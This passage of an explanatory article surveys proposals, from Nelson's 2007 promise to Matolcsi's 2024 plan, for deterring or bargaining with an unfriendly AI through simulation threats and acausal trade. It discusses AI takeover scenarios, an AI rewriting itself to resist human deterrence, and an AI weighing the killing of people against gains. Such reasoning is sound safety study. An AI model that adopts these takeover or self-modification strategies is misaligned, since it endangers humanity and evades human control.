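Nelson had claimed a "first-mover advantage" in his subject line, and one critic argued that the AI could take it back. Before it first looks at the outside world, the AI could rewrite itself so that it could not understand threats of this kind. The copy simulated by the friendly AI would make the same change at the same stage. The simulators would gain nothing by punishing a copy that no threat could influence, and the original, knowing this, could safely make the change.

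The obvious reply is to carry out the threat anyway. If the simulators shut off every copy that attacks, including those that have made themselves unable to understand why, the change protects nobody. A participant in the 2010 discussion worked out when an AI would still want to make it, using three probabilities:

- *Pb* is the chance that the original completes its calculation if it converts the Earth into computronium.
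- *Pg* is the chance that it completes the calculation if it leaves the Earth alone.
- *Pn* is the AI's credence that it is not in a simulation.

*Pb* is the larger of the first two, because once the Earth is gone nobody can switch the AI off. An AI that modifies itself will attack. It then succeeds with probability *Pb* if it is the original and has no chance if it is the copy, so its overall chance is *Pb* × *Pn*. An AI that leaves itself alone and spares people has a chance of *Pg* in either case. It should therefore modify itself only if

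*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*

If *Pb* is 0.99 and *Pg* is 0.95, the AI should modify itself only if *Pn* is above 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With *a* = 0.1 and *n* = 1, *Pn* is 0.9, and modifying itself would reduce the AI's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.89. If the AI thought people had only a 1 per cent chance of building a friendly AI, *Pn* would be 0.99, and modifying itself would raise its chance of success to 0.98. The participant concluded that people should not build an AI that rejects the simulation argument, because such an AI has a *Pn* of 1 and will always attack.

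The condition for attacking is the same whether or not the AI modifies itself. If the simulators punish every copy that attacks, an AI gains no more by making itself immune to the threat than by ignoring it.

But the people who made the promise might not keep it, because they would have to simulate an AI that they knew could not respond, and then shut it off for failing to respond. That is even harder to believe than the original promise, which at least had some connection with the copy's choice. The AI also has a problem. It has to make the change before it has learned anything about people or their promises, so it must estimate *Pn* with almost no evidence. The objection also defeats the proposal completely only if every rogue AI would protect itself in this way and would regard the simulation as a threat, when some might see it as an offer.

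### Nelson's list of 2012

All six items on the 2007 list concerned the AI's reasoning, goals or behaviour. Nelson revised the list on 8 December 2012, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, and sorted the failures into three groups. Only one was about the unfriendly AI, and the other two were about people and the friendly AI they might build.

One group covers futures in which a suitable simulation is impossible or needs too many resources. It includes gwern's worry about computing power and a blunt version of Vassar's doubt about commitment, that nobody will bother to run the simulation even if it needs few. People may also have no significant chance of building a friendly AI, in which case *a* is close to zero and so is *q*.

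Two further dangers in this group were not on the 2007 list. The simulated AI might escape and cause a catastrophe in a civilisation that was otherwise safe, and this risk would be a strong reason to break the promise. Society might also have ethical rules about creating intelligence that forbid the simulation. The Open Promise excuses people from anything blatantly unethical, so they could then keep the promise without running the simulation, and an AI that foresaw this would not be deterred.

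Nelson's second group contains cases where the simulation is possible but the unfriendly AI ignores it. He now treated the flawed reasoning and built-in axioms from 2007 as examples of a single problem, an AI that cannot conceive of or acknowledge being in a simulation. This worried him more than it had in 2007, when he had hoped that a machine might accept an argument that people dismiss. By 2012 he thought that whatever makes people ignore the argument might apply to many other powerful intelligences, perhaps all of them.

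The same group includes Vassar's point that other simulation arguments could overwhelm this one. Self-copying no longer has its own entry. Nelson still lists the AI that refuses to let anyone manipulate it, but he now attributes the refusal to its decision theory and adds that it might retaliate against coercion instead of ignoring it.

Nelson also considered an AI that values resources in proportion to the share of the cosmos it controls. Such an AI would spare people only if the reward justified the sacrifice. If it is 10 per cent confident that it is the copy, it makes the sacrifice nine times as often as it receives the reward, so the reward must be more than nine times as large. If people offer it one hundred-thousandth of their resources, the limit in the Open Promise, and both futures contain the same total, it will spare them only if it gives up less than about one part in 900,000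 by doing so. Nelson thought that even a tiny change in its behaviour might involve some minimum loss or risk. If that exceeded what people were willing to offer, he wrote, "we will be unable to cooperate at all". In 2007 he had written mostly about threats and punishment, but here he described a bargain, as norman noman had already done in reworking the proposal.

In the last group of futures, a promise made now has no effect on whether anyone runs the simulation later. People may lose the desire to keep it. If the promise is vague, they may fulfill it in some trivial, convenient way that would not have influenced any AI. This is a particular risk for the Open Promise, which leaves its content to be decided later. The promise could also be unnecessary, because a friendly AI might follow a decision theory that leads it to spend limited resources on deterrence automatically, even if the people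 alive at the time would prefer that it didn't. An unfriendly AI might then be deterred, but it would have been deterred just as well without the promise.

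## Later versions, from threats to trade with a future AI

Participants in the SL4 thread began to change Nelson's proposal soon after he posted it. One of them, writing as norman noman, worked with others to turn the one-sided threat into cooperation between the rogue AI and the friendly AI. Each simulates the other, and each leaves something for the other's goals in the future where it wins. This removes the first-mover advantage, because each AI acts on its prediction of the other, not on who made an offer first.

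Such an arrangement is usually called acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other would do. The two AIs cannot communicate because they exist in different possible futures. An AI that refuses to give in to threats, or retaliates against them as Nelson feared in 2012, might still accept a trade that leaves it better off.

### Counterfactual mugging

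In June 2010 a participant in an online discussion modelled Nelson's idea as "counterfactual mugging". In this thought experiment, a being called Omega predicts people's choices reliably and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin comes up tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

Once you have lost the toss, paying gets you nothing, so you would rather keep the money. But a person who would pay averages 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 per toss, while a person who would refuse averages $0, so before the toss you would want to be someone who pays.

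The unfriendly AI is in the position of the person whom Omega asks for $100. People might have built a friendly AI, but they didn't. If the unfriendly AI gives up a small share *s* of its world for people's benefit, the friendly AI that might have existed would have given a share *r* of its own world to the unfriendly AI's goal. Let *a* again be the chance that people build the friendly AI. If both worlds contain the same resources and the unfriendly AI wants as much of them as possible, the exchange benefits it on average when

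*ar* > (1 − *a*)*s*

With *a* = 0.1, the friendly AI has to offer more than nine times what it asks for, the same ratio as in Nelson's 2012 bargain.

The participant concluded from this that a disaster that ends civilisation and leaves no AI behind is much worse than an unfriendly AI, because an unfriendly AI can at least trade with the friendly one that might have existed. On this view, people should prefer the unfriendly AI to the disaster, as long as doing so barely reduces their chance of a friendly one. Another participant suggested keeping a possibly unfriendly AI ready in an "encrypted glass case" for use if some other catastrophe was about to kill everyone, but added that this could easily go wrong. It might also harm any aliens nearby who would otherwise have built a better AI. The first participant later became much less certain of the conclusion and saw no way to use it.

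The trade has a weakness that Nelson's version lacks. An unfriendly AI that knows it has won is in the position of someone who has seen the coin land on tails. It will keep its side of the trade only if it honours bargains it would have wanted to make beforehand. In Nelson's version, the AI does not know whether it has won, so it has a reason to comply even if it cares only about what happens from now on.

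### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2010, is a threat in the opposite direction, from a future AI to people living now. The AI would punish those who had not done enough to help create it, and fear of this punishment is supposed to make people help. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) treats it as another idea about dealings between people now and a future AI, and does not trace it to Nelson.

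### Anthropic capture and a message to the AI

Bostrom returned to simulations in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he used the term "anthropic capture" for cases in which an AI behaves well because it thinks it may be in a simulation whose makers reward good behavior. "Anthropic" refers here to reasoning about which of many possible observers one is. Because the AI's belief restrains it, it might behave well even if nobody ever ran a simulation. In Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal of 2016, as Turchin describes it, people would instead give their AI a goal that made it want to follow the lead of alien AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse.

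Turchin writes directly to the AI, offering about 40 arguments for sparing people. He expects any AI that tries to improve itself to read what people have written about AI, and he worries that much of this literature could serve as advice on taking over the world. His message is mainly for what he calls a "Young AI", one that has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous kind because it still lacks understanding and has to guard against competitors and people trying to stop it.

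In one argument, "Rolf Nelson's attack", a friendly AI tests all possible young rogue AIs. Turchin thinks Nelson's original promise still works but has a weak point: the rogue AI may doubt that anyone will build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to it in 2050, or that it will be able to model the rogue AI. Turchin therefore adds other possible testers. The rogue AI may be inside several nested simulations, and a self-improving AI would have its own reasons to test whether its successors are benevolent.

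He also asks for more than Nelson did. He wants the AI to behave as a fully benevolent AI would, using about a millionth of its resources. If it controlled a galaxy, that share would give people the energy of roughly 100,000 stars.

Many of the arguments resemble Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. The standard objection is that small chances can cancel each other out, as with Vassar's simulators who want the AI to attack. Turchin replies that the choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later but cannot undo killing them. This gives the AI a good reason to wait if it loses little by waiting. He estimates that publishing the message raises people's chance of survival by roughly 1 per cent. However, an AI that ignored all wagers of this kind would dismiss most of his 40 arguments at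 once, so having so many adds less protection than it might seem.

### Ten planets for one

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates that an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The small size of the loss does not by itself give the AI any reason to spare people. Yudkowsky compares it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse.

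Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tries to provide the reason. He knows of no earlier mention of the idea than Nelson's and does not claim that his own arguments are new. His plan is for a future in which people have built a superintelligence with good goals and have gone on to settle a large part of the universe:

1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. If computer simulations are not convincing enough, they can use real planets with fake stars overhead.
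2. When an AI takes over in one of these, they watch what it does. It should prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed.
3. It should then change its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real.
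4. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If not, the best it can hope for is a server to run on.

The change of code is meant for an AI that is not in a simulation. As the AI spreads through space, it will become more and more confident that its world is real, because simulating so much space would be a strange use of resources. By then, the change will have left it unable to harm people.

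Matolcsi's reward could influence even a paperclip maximiser, which Nelson's scheme could not, because the AI can turn ten real planets into paperclips. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if it is the original and gains ten if it is the copy. If *q* is the probability it assigns to being the copy, it should spare people when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). Matolcsi says the number ten is made up, and that the simulators can raise the reward or run more simulations if people's chance of success turns out to have been low.

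The reward depends on what the AI does. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two if it left some population alive and free. He would add ten for improvements to the Earth that both he and its inhabitants accepted. He considers working out what the simulators want an ordinary prediction problem for the AI.

#### The cost of delay

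An AI that spared people might lose more from the delay in settling the universe than from giving up one planet, because the fastest way to start might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, a year's delay might put up to one part in a hundred million out of reach.

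Matolcsi thinks people would readily contribute one part in ten million of their resources, which is ten times the loss from a year's delay and a hundredth of what Nelson's Open Promise allowed. He notes that if everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, 80 people could cover the loss from the delay. They would need more partners if the chance of building a friendly AI were below one half.

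#### Where the offer might fail

Matolcsi's offer mainly gives the AI a reason not to kill the people who survive its takeover. The AI still has to take over before it can keep its side of the bargain, and a few planets are worth little to it compared with gaining control. Matolcsi thinks it would probably not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might bomb the United States if that helped it take over.

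Another difficulty comes from Matolcsi's ethical rule that every being in the simulations, including the AI, should eventually be glad to have existed. An AI that found its life a constant misery could infer that these simulators would never have created it, so its world must be real and it could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather accept this weakness than give up the rule.

He had also hoped to get more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. Under his offer, the AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor with good goals, but would have only a 50 per cent chance if it merely spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them unnecessarily. After reading the comments, he agreed that this would probably fail, because other simulators could make the same AI competing offers.

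### Who would be left to pay

Matolcsi was responding to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Soares argued in 2022 that no decision theory makes an AI generous. It will trade with people only if that gets it more of what it wants, and he did not believe that people could fool a superintelligence about whether it was in a simulation. He also rejected a plan in which the AI gives people half of the universe and they use that half to simulate and reward it. If they return 1 per cent of the universe, the AI ends up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything. Matolcsi agrees that this plan cannot work. In his own plan, the reward comes from futures in which people never lost control.

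Soares doubted that there are enough such futures. He reasoned in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A person might give humanity a 20 per cent chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches. Similarly, someone who has not checked a sum may think it 20 per cent likely to be right, although it is either right in all branches or wrong in all of them. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, humanity succeeds in about one branch in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could not obtain one star for each lost branch even by trading all their matter.

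Matolcsi and another commenter thought it implausible that the outcome could be so fixed. They asked Soares to suppose that his work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by only one part in ten billion. His parents might have had a different child if a single quantum event had gone differently, so that event alone would have changed the odds by at least that much. One in ten billion is about four trillion times the chance of winning 75 coin tosses in a row. The commenter admitted that the argument was untidy, and that trade would still be difficult if only one branch in ten billion survived.

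Soares answered that he had meant 75 tosses as the point at which survivors can no longer offer a star, not as an estimate of people's chances. He agreed that 75 tosses would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could begin 50 years ago, since so many different people would then be born. But the survivors in those branches would be more distant relations, with less reason to care about us in particular and many more lost civilisations to rescue. They might also be unable to tell which of the civilisations they could imagine had existed, and so waste nearly everything they offered on ones that never did.

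In private, Matolcsi proposed a bet with Soares on which of them a panel of judges would find right. While they were working out the terms, he persuaded Soares that the last objection was wrong. Survivors can watch for real aliens in their own part of the universe who are about to release an unfriendly AI, and make the offer to that AI, so they do not have to guess which civilisations existed.

Soares conceded this but thought it made the simulation unnecessary, because the watchers could reveal themselves and buy the aliens from their AI. If people's survival depends on such a purchase, it also depends on what the buyers want with them, and Soares expected the result to be strange rather than nice. He granted that the share of buyers acting under a bargain rather than on a whim was not vanishingly small. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations, because an AI might eventually establish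 that no friendly aliens are within its reach.

### Whether the simulations help

Several commenters who liked the trade thought the simulations added nothing to it. They argued that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will consider how much the other side would offer and how likely the other side was to exist. A million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth no more to it than one that gives it ten million. The other side could also accurately predict the AI's behaviour instead of simulating it, which would work just as well and avoid creating minds that might suffer.

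Matolcsi agreed about AIs that reason this way, but he was less confident than the commenters that the first AI to take over would be one of them. An AI that ignored a trade with a possible partner might still worry that it was a simulated copy, and a large number of copies would give it more reason to worry. Running the simulations would use few resources compared with those handed over in the trade.

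Another commenter pointed out that the unfriendly AI could respond by simulating its own younger self, the self-copying strategy from Nelson's 2007 list. The commenter expected both sides to negotiate an ordinary settlement, in which people with a small chance of winning get a correspondingly small share. Matolcsi replied that a small share was all he wanted. He added that the unfriendly AI would have to outbid people as well as out-simulate them. Many people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would lose by giving up more than one for it.

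Even a trade that both sides would accept could come too late. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant trading partners would do. If the partners know this, they have less reason to reward its early restraint.

### Keeping the promise

Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in 2024 because he expected to feel differently later. Once he and his friends had been safe for a million years, he might think ten planets too much to give up to save people in another future. Critics doubted that his promise would solve this same follow-through problem. One compared it to a child vowing to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures, and then ignoring the vow as an adult.

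Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The critic replied that this share is trivial to the adult only because extra money is worth less and less to him. A future society that valued every additional galaxy equally would feel the loss much more. Matolcsi's best reply is that a small group could keep the promise using its own resources, without the whole society's agreement. This assumes the group controls some resources and is free to use them this way.

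Others warned against firm promises because bargaining with unseen agents might expose people to blackmail. Matolcsi accepted this and weakened his commitment. If he lives to see people succeed and no serious objection has emerged, he will argue for the plan and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it. He also said he would now describe the plan as insurance, in which civilisations that do not yet know how competent they are agree that those that succeed will spend resources rescuing those that fail. But Soares thought failures would be correlated. If the same mistakes destroy nearly all civilisations, few are left to rescue the others.

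### The dispute after 2024

One critic objected that none of this changes what people should do now, because the resources for any rescue have to come from worlds where people succeed. Making success more likely is therefore still the best way to help the other worlds. Matolcsi largely agreed, but he thought the argument should change what people say about the danger. He considered it a strong argument against claiming a probability above 80 per cent that an AI will kill literally everyone. He also thought that people who warn parents that their children will die should mention that promising a billionth of humanity's future resources might reduce the risk. The critic replied that losing control of the future would be a catastrophe even if the AI kept some people alive.

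Later posts that link to Matolcsi's take up related questions. One from May 2025 asks in its title whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue others. This could make sense if failures are correlated, since civilisations that chose their strategies at random would be less likely to fail together. "Notes on fatalities from AI takeover" followed in September 2025, and a February 2026 post asks in its title whether "reward-seekers", AIs that pursue reward, will respond to distant incentives.
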